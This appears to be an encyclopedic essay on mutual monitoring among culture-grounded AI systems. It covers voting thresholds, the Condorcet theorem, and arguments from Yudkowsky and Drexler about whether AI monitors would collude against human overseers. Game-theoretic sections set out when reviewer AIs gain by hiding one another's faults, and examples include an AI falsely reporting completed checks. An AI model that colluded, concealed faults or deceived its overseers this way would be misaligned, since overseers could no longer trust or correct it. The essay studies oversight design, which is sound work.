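# Can AI systems from different cultures, each checking the others, be aligned with humanity as a whole?

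## What the proposal is and what it would have to achieve

Mutual monitoring among culture-grounded AI systems is a proposal for keeping artificial intelligence acceptable to humanity as a whole. Many AI systems would work side by side, each judging by the values of a different culture. Each would also inspect what the others do, and could report or block what it found wrong. The hope is that one system will catch a fault that another overlooks, and that the others will stop a judgment that suits only one culture. The proposal aims for aggregate alignment, in which what the whole group of AIs does is acceptable to humanity as a whole, even if no single system is acceptable to everyone.

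### Language models, agents and alignment

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes its basic training objective as correctly predicting how an incomplete piece of text will continue. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. In post-training, they refine the model, either by fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples) or by rewarding outputs that people or automatic tests rate well. Users steer the finished model with a prompt, the text it receives as input.

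An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little human oversight. The language model is called the agent's backbone model. Several agents may share one backbone, so five agents with five cultural identities may be a single set of weights given five different prompts.

Alignment research tries to make models safe to use, which skill at predicting text does not ensure. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals whatever it does to other people, from social alignment, where it pursues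 goals consistent with those of society, counting everyone it affects. One of their examples is a recommendation system that is directly aligned but socially misaligned. It keeps people engaged on a social network, as its engineer intended, but political polarisation rises sharply and the engineer changes nothing.

The question of whom an AI system should be aligned with arises as soon as the people it affects disagree, which can happen even within one household. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2022), in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, imagines a domestic robot that serves two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. He also imagines a battlefield adviser to a lieutenant, sergeants and soldiers who differ in their careers, families and appetite for risk. He argues that if people are not aligned with one another, a system can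 hardly be aligned with humans in general. One reader replied that the world could still be better in ways that would please almost everyone, for example by saving a person who is dying of cancer. Miller answered that people cannot even agree to spend much public money on research into longer lives. Alignment research has mostly avoided the issue. Smart and colleagues annotated 94 papers on value alignment and found that the majority never define values.

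### Three ways to ground an AI in a culture

A culture-grounded AI is an AI system prompted, trained or built to judge by the values of a particular culture. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) say that such a system's responses should match the distribution of judgments within the community across many culturally sensitive situations. Members of a culture disagree, so an AI that always gave the most common answer would misrepresent them. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 150 people in each of four communities (China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore) and found that restricting the sample to particular subgroups shifted the estimate of what the community values.

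The easiest method is to assign the model an identity in a prompt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (July 2026) tested this on four leading models in thirteen combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Egypt and English in Kenya. It compared the models' answers with those that people in each country gave to the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of social, political and moral attitudes. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) used a more detailed prompt that added region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and editing one sentence can change a reviewer's assigned identity from Brazilian to Nigerian.

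Further training on a culture's data goes deeper, because it changes the model's weights. *Aligned but Flattened* also tried this, fine-tuning models on some World Values Survey data and testing them on data held back from training. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise used targeted fine-tuning to bring a model's answers closer to a population's. Some national models are made this way. Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy announced a government-backed model in *Nigeria Launches Landmark AI Model Powered by Awarri*. Its developer, Awarri, describes it in *N-ATLaS-LLM* as a fine-tuned version of Llama-3 8B, a model from the American company Meta. The Nigerian version supports Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and English. Its makers set out to serve Nigerian languages, which is a different aim from reproducing Nigerian moral judgments.

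The third method is to use a model that a developer in another country built separately, with its own data and training. This is by far the most expensive method, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also gives the best reason to expect different mistakes as well as different values. But the developer's location is weak evidence of either. Yao and colleagues note that training text is culturally lopsided and that models often lean towards Western or English-speaking views. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one that may come from another country.

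### What one AI can inspect and what it can do

In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of five agents prompted with the cultural identities of Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. They chose these five because they differ substantially. Suppose five such AIs review the proposed actions of a sixth, which runs a medical service for clinics in all five countries.

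The reviewers can read the messages and documents that the sixth AI writes, although these can be false. They can check its actions against logs of the files it opened, the orders it placed and the records it changed, but the logs do not show why it acted. They may also see its chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. This reasoning can indicate the AI's purpose, but it may omit what mattered, and a developer may withhold it. Reviewers would currently learn little from reading the weights directly, because researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly.

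A reviewer that finds something wrong can report it to a person or an institution, vote on whether to stop the action, or veto it. A report leaves the decision with people and has no effect unless somebody acts on it. With a majority vote, three of the five AIs decide. If each AI has a veto, the strictest one decides, and every false alarm halts legitimate work in a clinic. The same five reviewers could therefore allow too much or block too much, depending on which of these powers their designers gave them.

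### Agreed faults and contested cases

Suppose the sixth AI proposes to tell the clinics' managers that it has checked every prescription for dangerous interactions, when it has checked half of them. This is an agreed fault, meaning conduct that every culture involved would condemn, because the AI would be deceiving the people it works for. To deal with it, the reviewers have to notice that the message doesn't match the log, and then say so. Their values don't need to differ or be especially refined.

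Now suppose a patient is gravely ill, and the sixth AI proposes telling the family first and letting them decide how much the patient should know. Two of the reviewers condemn this as a breach of the patient's rights, while three accept it as the family's proper role. (The split is invented, and the argument does not depend on which cultures fall on which side.) The case is contested, meaning that some of the cultures condemn the conduct and others accept it. Better detection cannot resolve it, since all five reviewers already have the same facts.

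Korinek and Balwit explain the distinction with a society that agrees option A is better than both B and C but has no agreed ranking of B and C. Its shared preferences form a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. By their definition, an AI violates social alignment when its choice contradicts a ranking on which society generally agrees. Where there is no such ranking, no choice counts as a violation, though any choice may remain contentious. They also expect larger groups to agree on less than smaller ones. Adding another culture would therefore add a reviewer that might notice a false report, but it might also reduce the range of conduct on which the cultures agree.

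Reviewers from different cultures would probably agree on some faults. Miller, despite his doubts, accepts that most people in most cultures rank murder as worse than assault, assault as worse than theft, and theft as worse than voluntary trade. But people can agree on a word and still disagree about when it applies. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) discusses a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and justice, but substantive differences over what the principles mean and how to apply them. Similarly, all five reviewers might condemn deception, but only two might consider silence at a patient's bedside deceptive.

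### Three claims that can fail separately

For the proposal to work, each AI must represent its culture's values. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) divides this into two requirements: an agent must express its assigned values when it first goes into use, and it must still hold them after repeated discussion with other agents. Measured differences between such agents are smaller than those between the human populations they represent. If the AIs answer much alike, a panel of five provides something closer to one opinion than to five.

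The proposal also needs the AIs to notice one another's faults and act on them. Whether they do so does not depend on how faithfully each represents its culture. Five AIs with identical values might well expose the false prescription report if they had different weaknesses, while five with sharply different values might all miss it, or all notice it and keep quiet.

Finally, the joint verdict has to be acceptable to humanity. Faithful and vigilant AIs would still divide two against three over the patient's family, so the proposal needs a rule for combining their five verdicts into one decision. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, face the same problem for all of humanity. They define the will of humanity at a given time as the set {w₁, w₂, …, w_N}, where each w is one person's considered preferences over all possible futures and N is the number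 of people alive. To get a recommendation from this set, they say, requires an aggregation function, which is a rule for combining the entries. They take no firm position on which rule is right.

No experiment has tested all of this together. Researchers have tested parts of it, usually with survey questions or staged tasks, but success on one part is weak evidence of success on the others. For example, an AI might reproduce Mexican survey answers well and still fail to report another AI's dishonesty.

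### Three readings of "humanity as a whole"

Gabriel argues that the task is to find a fair way for people who will keep disagreeing about morality to choose principles for AI, and he examines three kinds of answer. These correspond roughly to three possible meanings of "acceptable to humanity as a whole".

Alignment with humanity as a whole could mean alignment with what most people want. Voting is the natural method, and it treats people as equals, but somebody must first decide whether the voters are individuals or states. In the five-country panel, China has about 1.4 billion people, more than twice as many as the other four countries combined, so a view held by three-quarters of Chinese people would win a vote of individuals even if nobody elsewhere shared it. If each AI had one vote instead, New Zealand's five million people would have as much say as China's 1.4 billion.

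Alignment with humanity as a whole could also mean following principles that no large group rejects. This comes close to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principle for different religious or philosophical reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, for which scholars have found support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Rights against being harmed have wide support but leave many decisions open. Adding rights to goods and services would guide an AI more fully, but these have less support. This standard would rule out the false prescription report but might not cover the case of the patient's family. It also needs a threshold for how large a group must be for its rejection to count, and New Zealand might fall below it.

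The remaining reading is alignment with what fair representatives would agree to. Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to value human control and to oppose large gaps between those who gain from the technology and those who lose. Representatives who did not know whether they would be the patient or the patient's daughter, or in which country, might prefer a procedure, such as asking every patient in advance how much they want to be told, to a verdict. But the agreement is hypothetical, and whoever works out its terms has much power over them.

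A majority could support a policy of telling the family first while a large minority firmly rejected it, and people choosing behind a veil of ignorance could prefer a policy of asking in advance. Anyone who calls the panel's verdict humanity's verdict therefore has to say which of these standards it meets.

Supporters of the proposal hold that AIs with different values and different makers would catch what any one of them missed or concealed, so the group could be safer than its members. Some critics expect the AIs to side with one another against the people they serve, either by colluding, which Bengio and colleagues define as cooperating secretly in ways that typically harm others, or by tacitly tolerating one another's faults. Other critics hold that even honest and watchful AIs could not determine humanity's collective judgment, because no rule for combining the judgments of many cultures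 meets every reasonable demand of fairness and consistency at once.

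## The case that different AIs can keep one another in check

People who favour many AI systems usually start from the alternative, a single system good enough to need no supervision. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer who spent thirteen years at Microsoft, calls the two possibilities Singleton and Plural in *Two AI futures to choose from*. In the Singleton future, the most trustworthy people happen to finish first and build one extremely powerful AI, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. In the Plural future, almost everyone has access to capable AI, and people are safe because they can use it to defend themselves and check one another.

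In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) hopes that people will "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". He thinks concentrated power is the greatest risk, and argues that wide access lets defenders secure their own websites and that several competing companies are much less risky than one. He would change his mind if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction. This is a large exception, because others need time to notice a fault and respond. If one system could do irreversible harm before its rivals reacted, each additional system would add another chance of disaster.

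David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, made a similar argument in *Wired* in 2023. He pointed out that societies have restrained powerful people by setting them against rivals, and he proposed giving AI systems separate, traceable identities so they could hold one another accountable.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, go further than Naam or Brin. They hold that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for a sufficiently general AI, so the only realistic course is to manage misalignment. They propose "agentic neurodivergence", or deliberately designing AI agents to pursue different objectives. One agent might maximise good outcomes, another follow moral rules, another seek the truth and another look for novelty. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control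 in AI development* compares the result to a natural ecosystem. It would have no central controller, since that would be another AI that nobody could fully control. People would instead team up with whichever agents were closest to human interests and use them to restrain the rest.

### Is perfect alignment impossible?

The proof rests on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*, apply this result to AI agents. For any program M and input x, one can build an agent that simulates M on x, keeps changing its answers while the simulation continues, and gives a constant answer once the simulation stops. The agent's behaviour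 settles down exactly when M halts. An algorithm that could tell, for every agent, whether its behaviour will settle down would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

This reasoning is sound, but it applies only to methods that must work for every possible agent, and developers need guarantees only for the agents they deploy. No general method can decide whether every program halts, yet it is easy to show that a program that counts to ten and then stops will halt. Likewise, it is easy to show that an agent that refuses every request has stable behaviour. Nobody can give a comparable guarantee for a large language model today because researchers understand such models poorly, and Turing's theorem does not show that they always will.

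The proof also doesn't show that any particular AI is misaligned. An agent might treat people well for as long as it runs, even though nobody could have proved in advance that it would. The proof is about stability, which is different from alignment. An agent is stable if it gives the same harmful answer every time, and it can be unstable just because it keeps varying its answers, even when all of them are harmless.

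A second argument uses Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which establish that any consistent formal system able to express enough arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues infer that a general AI will have to rely on heuristics or outside data for such statements, which makes it unpredictable, and that any system supervising it will be incomplete too. But getting from unprovable statements to harmful conduct requires a separate argument, since an AI could be unable to prove some theorem and still never lie to a patient.

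If undecidability were a reason not to trust one AI, it would also be a reason not to trust a group of AIs that check one another, because a group exchanging messages is itself a computation. In the supplement, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that steering an AI's behaviour is impossible for the same reason as predicting it. Yet in the main article they write that the same uncomputability ensures that people or allied AIs can counteract harmful actions. It does not ensure this, because being unable to predict a system does not give anyone the power to correct it.

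The case for many AIs can rest solely on the premise that developers sometimes make mistakes they don't notice, which hardly anyone disputes, and doesn't need the theorem.

### AIs as branches of government

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team, take constitutional government as their model. They compare the dominant alignment method, training on people's ratings, to a parent correcting a child, and think it cannot scale to billions of agents. They point out that human societies can work without everyone being virtuous because they have courts, markets and bureaucracies, whose rules and roles outlast the people in them, and they think AI agents will need equivalents.

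Evans and his co-authors therefore propose something close to mutual monitoring. They say governments will need AIs with "distinct, explicitly invested values" to check the AIs of private companies and of other branches of government, which would check them in return. A labour department's AI might check whether a company's hiring algorithm disadvantages some groups. A judicial AI might assess whether risk scores from an executive agency's AI meet constitutional standards. Evans and his co-authors say the founders of the United States would have recognised the principle that "no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself". People would remain in these institutions alongside the AIs.

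The comparison is useful because a constitution divides powers as well as bringing together different views. It gives one body the budget, another the courts and another the army, so that each needs the others' cooperation. For the five reviewers that watch the clinics' medical AI, a similar design might give one organisation custody of the logs, another the power to halt an order and another the right to replace a reviewer. No reviewer could retrain or switch off another. Without some such arrangement, five AIs with different values could all depend on one company that can quickly change any of them.

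AIs differ from officials in ways that weaken the comparison. Checks and balances work partly because people are individually weak. Someone who wants to seize power needs soldiers, clerks and allies, and other people notice the recruiting. An AI might be able to copy itself and share memories among the copies, and would then need fewer recruits. Officials also tend to guard the powers of their office, out of pride or ambition, while an AI reviewer will do so only if its training or instructions lead it to. The main objection to the proposal is that AIs might instead side with one another.

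### How many faults five monitors would catch

Five reviewers with equal powers resemble a jury more than a government, and the best-known mathematical argument for juries dates from 1785. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Suppose the question has a correct answer, the number of voters n is odd, and each voter independently has the same probability p of being right. Then the probability that the majority is right is

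P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if p is greater than one half (and less than 1), P(n) rises as the group grows and approaches certainty. With voters who are right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, a majority of eleven 92% and a majority of twenty-one 97%.

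Each condition matters. If voters are right less than half the time, larger groups do worse. When each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 32% of the time, and in a group of eleven, 25%. Independence means that, given the correct answer, one voter's error doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. The theorem doesn't apply to questions without a correct answer, because "the probability of being right" then has no meaning.

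A monitor can miss a fault or raise a false alarm, so the number of alarms needed to block an action matters as much as the number of monitors. Suppose each of the five monitors catches 70% of faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of innocent actions, independently of the others. If one alarm is enough to block an action, a fault gets through only when all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. But the panel also blocks 41% of innocent actions, because the probability that none of the five raises an alarm is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If three alarms are needed, the panel catches 84% of faults and blocks fewer than 1% of innocent actions.

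The table gives the results for every threshold. The last two columns are for a hypothetical case in which the medical AI proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are faulty.

| Alarms needed to block | Share of faults caught | Share of innocent actions blocked | Faults caught, of 100 | Innocent actions blocked, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor working alone | 70% | 10% | 70 | 990 |
| 1 of 5 | 99.8% | 41% | 100 | 4,054 |
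| 2 of 5 | 97% | 8.1% | 97 | 806 |
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 0.86% | 84 | 85 |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 0.05% | 53 | 5 |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.001% | 17 | 0 |

This is the best quantitative argument for mutual monitoring. With a threshold of two or three alarms, five mediocre monitors catch more faults than one does and obstruct less legitimate work. Under the one-alarm rule, which looks safest, about 98% of blocked actions are innocent, and clinic staff who saw that many false alarms would probably start to ignore them. A designer could combine thresholds, for example by sending an action to a person after two alarms and halting it after three.

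The gains depend on the monitors making different mistakes. If all five always made the same mistakes, every threshold would give the same result as a single monitor.

### Why culture might make the mistakes different

The writers discussed so far want AIs to differ, but none of them proposes cultural differences. Naam cares about who owns and uses the AIs, and Brin about giving each AI a separate identity. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues vary what an agent tries to maximise. The values Evans and colleagues name are transparency, equity and due process. They also hold that an agent's identity matters less than its ability to fill its role, just as a courtroom works whoever the judge is. On that view, a Brazilian AI and a Nigerian AI that audited the same logs under the same rules would be interchangeable.

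Supporters also need to show that cultural differences in particular would help AIs check one another. People raised in different cultures learn to notice different things, and an AI that learned from a culture's texts and its people's judgments might do the same. Suppose the medical AI records that a patient consented to an operation, when her eldest son signed the form. A reviewer that learned from records in which patients sign for themselves might check the signature, while one that learned from records in which sons routinely sign for their mothers might overlook it. Or suppose the AI reports that a pharmacist in Lagos approved an order on a day when the pharmacy was closed for a Nigerian public holiday. The Nigerian reviewer is the most likely to notice the problem.

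In these examples, the AIs can check one another mostly because they know and notice different things, and differences in their values matter little. They know and notice different things because they learned from different material, and giving one model five cultural prompts would not reproduce that.

Evans and colleagues cite evidence that a variety of perspectives improves reasoning. Their earlier work found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate in their chains of thought, with distinct points of view that question and correct one another. When they deliberately strengthened this pattern, they found that it accounted for some of the models' advantage on hard problems. But each debate took place inside a single model. The finding supports argument as a way of reasoning, but it isn't evidence that separately built or culturally different AIs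 make independent mistakes.

Cultural difference also creates a problem for Condorcet's framework, because it undermines the assumption that a correct answer exists. The theorem still applies to agreed faults, where the question is whether the AI did what it said it did. But in contested cases, such as whether to tell a patient's family first, adding reviewers would not bring the majority closer to a correct answer.

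A threshold that suits one kind of case can also cause problems in the other. A designer who read the table might choose a threshold of two alarms because it catches 97% of faults. The same threshold would block every action that any two of the five cultures condemned, including telling the family first, so a rule chosen to catch lies would settle a moral dispute in favour of the minority. The designer could limit this by making each reviewer state whether it is reporting a factual discrepancy or a moral objection, and counting the two separately.

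### Does joint failure become exponentially less likely?

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues make a mathematical claim that resembles the one-alarm calculation. They write that for n independent agents with orthogonal (unrelated) objectives, the probability that all of them adopt harmful behaviour "decreases exponentially with n". If each agent turns harmful with probability q, independently of the rest, the probability that all n do so is qⁿ. With five agents and q at 10%, this is one in 100,000.

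The formula assumes that the agents behave independently, which unrelated objectives do not guarantee. An AI that maximises crop yields and one that maximises a hospital's income have unrelated goals, but both might do better by hiding problems from inspectors. If a shared flaw has probability c of making every agent harmful at once, the chance of joint failure is at least c, however many agents there are.

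If each of n agents independently has a probability q of turning harmful, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at 10%, that is 41% for five agents and 65% for ten. Adding agents therefore makes it less likely that all of them fail but more likely that at least one does. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the sound agents can stop the harmful ones in time, and Naam's exception for extinction risk applies here.

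In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, an earlier version of the article, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) make the exponential claim and then promise to test it on current models. The test was a series of debates on ten ethical questions, such as whether factory farming should be banned regardless of a society's traditions and whether anyone who is suffering should have a right to assisted dying. Some questions mentioned culture, but no agent had a cultural identity. The assigned roles included a conservation advocate, a technological optimist, a human advocate and a problem solver focused only on efficiency.

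Two sets of models debated all ten questions. One set, which the paper classes as proprietary, included ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok-2. A human expert on AI ethics joined its debates to provoke the models and challenge their commitment to human values. The other set consisted of open models, whose weights anyone can download. Two of these, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, had instructions to be subversive, and TinyLlama argued for extreme measures such as rule by AI to enforce ecological balance. The agents spoke in turn, and the provocateurs intervened 30%, 50% and 70% of the way through each debate. A debate ended after 50 comments, after 45 minutes or when the agents began to repeat themselves. The debates produced 1,029 comments.

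To detect changes of opinion, the researchers gave each comment a stability score based on its meaning (40%), complexity (30%) and emotional tone (30%). They counted a sharp drop in the score as a change of opinion, and attributed it to a provocateur if it came soon after a similar comment from one or followed the provocateur's own changes of position. This method measures changes of opinion only loosely. The meaning component compares each comment with the previous seven in the conversation, most of which come from other speakers. An agent that repeated its original view after everyone else had moved on could therefore look unstable. So could an agent that restated the same view more angrily or at greater length.

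The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions and mostly disagreed with the human provocateur. Their comments fell into at most five clusters of similar meaning, while the open models' comments fell into more than twelve. The open models changed their opinions often, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attributed most of those changes to the two subversive agents. They conclude that the open models' diversity makes a group of AIs more resilient because it prevents the group from converging on a harmful view. They also see a danger in the proprietary models' firmness, since an AI that nobody can persuade would be hard to correct if its opinions were bad.

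The experiment does not support the exponential claim. The researchers never varied the number of agents, so they could not observe how it affects the risk of joint failure. They also did not measure the kind of failure the claim is about, because the reported results cover what the agents said in conversation, and no agent inspected another's actions or could block them. The comparison between the two sets of models is also hard to interpret. The open models faced two AI provocateurs and the proprietary models faced one human, and Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains some of the difference in results.

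Some of the results weaken this case. Two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the subversive agents and seldom opposed them. A third, OpenChat, changed its position under their influence more than any other model. If a monitor is this easy to persuade, the AI it is watching could talk it out of a correct alarm.

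## The case that the AIs would side with one another

A monitor that nobody could persuade to drop an alarm might still keep quiet because reporting would leave it worse off. Critics who expect this argue that AIs with quite different goals can have the same reason to leave a fault unreported, even if they don't like one another or share a culture. They also argue that people can lose control of their affairs even when no AI commits a fault.

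### What two monitors gain by keeping quiet

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes the best-known version of the argument in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He is writing about superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people at almost everything. He argues that twenty of them with different goals would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He imagines an AI that secretly wants only paperclips checking the designs of an AI that secretly wants only staples. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that let its designs through. The checker would have reason to agree even if it didn't care about staples, because it would prefer half a universe of paperclips to none.

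The same incentive can arise between two of the five reviewers that watch the clinics' medical AI. Suppose the Brazilian and Nigerian reviewers also inspect each other, and each finds that the other has been approving prescriptions it never checked. Each can report this or stay silent. The overseers reward an AI that reports and retrain any AI they catch. In the table, the first number shows how well the outcome serves the Brazilian AI's goals, and the second shows the same for the Nigerian AI. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters at first.

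| | Nigerian AI stays silent | Nigerian AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Brazilian AI stays silent** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Brazilian AI reports** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single review, each AI does better by reporting, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other stays silent, and 1 instead of 0 if the other reports. So both report, as the designers intended, and each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had stayed silent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the overseers depend on the AIs failing to reach the outcome they both prefer.

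Repeated reviews make it easier for both AIs to stay silent. Let δ be the probability, after each review, that the two AIs will face each other again. Suppose each stays silent until the other reports, and from then on always reports. An AI that keeps silent can expect a total of 3/(1 − δ). One that reports now gets 4 once and can expect 1 in every later review, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Silence is at least as good when δ is one third or more, and δ would be far higher than that for reviewers that work together every day. Raising the reward for reporting from 4 to 5 raises the threshold only to one half. Silence still isn't certain, because if both AIs always report, neither gains by switching to silence alone. The threat of retaliation fails if the overseers replace a reported AI or erase its memory.

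Mutual prediction can have a similar effect in a single review. Suppose the Brazilian AI thinks there is a probability r that the Nigerian AI will make the same choice it does. It then expects 3r from silence and 4 − 3r from reporting, so silence looks better when r is above two thirds. Two copies of one model might well be that confident. Decision theorists disagree about whether they should act on that confidence. One school holds that an agent should ignore the correlation because its choice doesn't cause the other's, so reporting is still best. Another, logical decision theory, holds that an agent should choose as if it were settling what every agent with the same reasoning will do.

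### Why people might not get a seat at the table

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023) argues that superintelligences might predict one another well because a given situation and goal have a best action, so the better reasoners are, the more alike they should reason. Each could then work out what the others would do by consulting its own reasoning. People couldn't take part, because they would reason differently and the AIs could not predict them as well. The essay compares people to a third suspect whose alibi doesn't match the one two old friends would both think of.

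This step is weaker than it looks, because two reasoners that use the same method will still act differently if they have different information or goals, and an AI that knows how another thinks may not know what the other wants. The essay's other standard argument is meant to address this problem. AIs that could read one another's values might build a successor whose goals were a weighted sum of their own and give it all their resources, so that each was guaranteed a share of the gains. But a method that lets one AI verify another's values could also help people verify them, if people had an AI they trusted to use it. The essay's answer is that none of the AIs would have a reason to share the method honestly.

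The essay's main argument, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that powerful parties that hate one another often combine against weaker ones, as rival colonial nations did, because they can negotiate with one another faster and more often than with anyone else. In its example, a member of a tribe offers to help one of two rival nations against the other. The nations meet far more often with each other than with the tribe. One nation uses the tribe member's offer as a bargaining chip, the other makes that nation a better offer, and they agree on a division that leaves the tribe out.

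The analogy fits AIs that bargain freely and control something worth dividing. Five reviewers that can only send alarms to a hospital board have little to divide. The analogy fits better if the same AIs also order the medicines, advise the ministries and run the payment systems in their five countries, since each could then offer the others something the board could not match.

### Drexler's reply

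K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gives the fullest answer to the deal argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that AIs can collude only under particular conditions, and that designers can prevent those conditions. He restated the argument in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which lists six conditions that help AIs collude and six opposite conditions that hinder them. The last column of the table applies these conditions to the five reviewers.

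| Condition | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | The five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many | Few |
| How many must join in | Only some | All | All five if one alarm blocks an action; three if blocking takes three alarms |
| Likeness | Shared histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Different values, but perhaps one backbone model |
| Communication | Free | Narrow and controlled | Free, if they debate their verdicts |
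| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, with little visible | Repeated |
| Knowledge of these circumstances | Common to all | Lacking | Depends on what the designers disclose |

The designers could improve most of these. They could add reviewers from other makers, keep the reviewers from talking until they had filed their verdicts, and clear each one's memory between cases. But some of these changes would make the monitoring worse. A reviewer with no memory of earlier cases can't notice that the medical AI has told the same lie every Friday for a month, and reviewers that never talk can't correct one another's mistakes.

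Adding reviewers helps only if a few dissenters can expose the rest. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of refusing to collude. If one alarm is enough to block an action, five reviewers all stay silent 33% of the time, and twenty do so about 1% of the time. If blocking takes a majority, collusion among five succeeds when at least three stay silent, which happens 94% of the time, and a larger panel makes success even more likely. The one-alarm rule is the best defence against collusion, but it also blocks more innocent work than any other rule. These figures assume that the reviewers decide independently, which AIs that predicted one another would not do.

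One reader objected to Drexler that dictators keep their inner circles small because a plotter can more easily find enough allies in a larger one. Drexler replied that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among people, and that among AIs deliberate diversity "can almost guarantee failures of AI-to-AI alignment". Both points can be true, because a plotter needs only some of the circle as allies, but anyone who learns of the plot can expose it.

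The AIs have to be truly different, though. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, a later comment on the dispute, contrasts the many different AI services Drexler expected with ChatGPT, which arrived as identical copies of one general model. Using five cultural prompts on the same underlying model would have the same weakness. Drexler accepts that copies might back up one another's deceptions, and says designers should for some purposes treat them as a single source of information.

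### Yudkowsky's answer

When Drexler published the argument again in 2022, Yudkowsky replied in the discussion below it. He thought it was hubris to expect AIs much smarter than people to stay in a trap people had designed if the AIs could all do better by cooperating. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires "something like a theorem". He had claimed only that some arrangements of AIs would resist collusion, so showing that one arrangement would fail to do so did not refute him.

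Yudkowsky granted that some possible group of superintelligences would betray one another, but he thought the question was which AIs developers could produce with current training methods, whose results they don't understand. He also accepted that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked what good they would do if somebody built stronger ones six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker AIs to design defences and rehearse attacks, so that strong protection would be in place before the stronger AIs arrived.

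Drexler is right that collusion is not inevitable. But a hospital that relies on five reviewers needs to know that its own arrangement works, not just that some safe arrangement exists. Yudkowsky's concession makes his argument much weaker for AIs that can't yet read one another's code or plan far ahead.

Another of his objections applies to mutual monitoring even if no AI colludes. AIs that spy on one another have to reason about other minds, adversaries and deception, the skills that would make them most dangerous. He would rather have one AI that works on a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it thinks about minds at all. Nobody could build a culture-grounded monitor that way, because to judge whether a message would mislead a patient's family in Lagos, for example, it has to understand both the family and the AI that wrote the message.

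### What cultural difference adds to the bargain

Yudkowsky holds that AIs with different goals could still cooperate against people, and that even with only two AIs, their goals would have to be almost exactly opposite to prevent it. A commenter disagreed, arguing that two AIs that each wanted to remake the universe would be in a zero-sum contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Another pointed out that both would still prefer an even chance of winning to being switched off together. If winning is worth 1 to each AI, and losing or being switched off is worth 0, an even chance of winning is worth one half.

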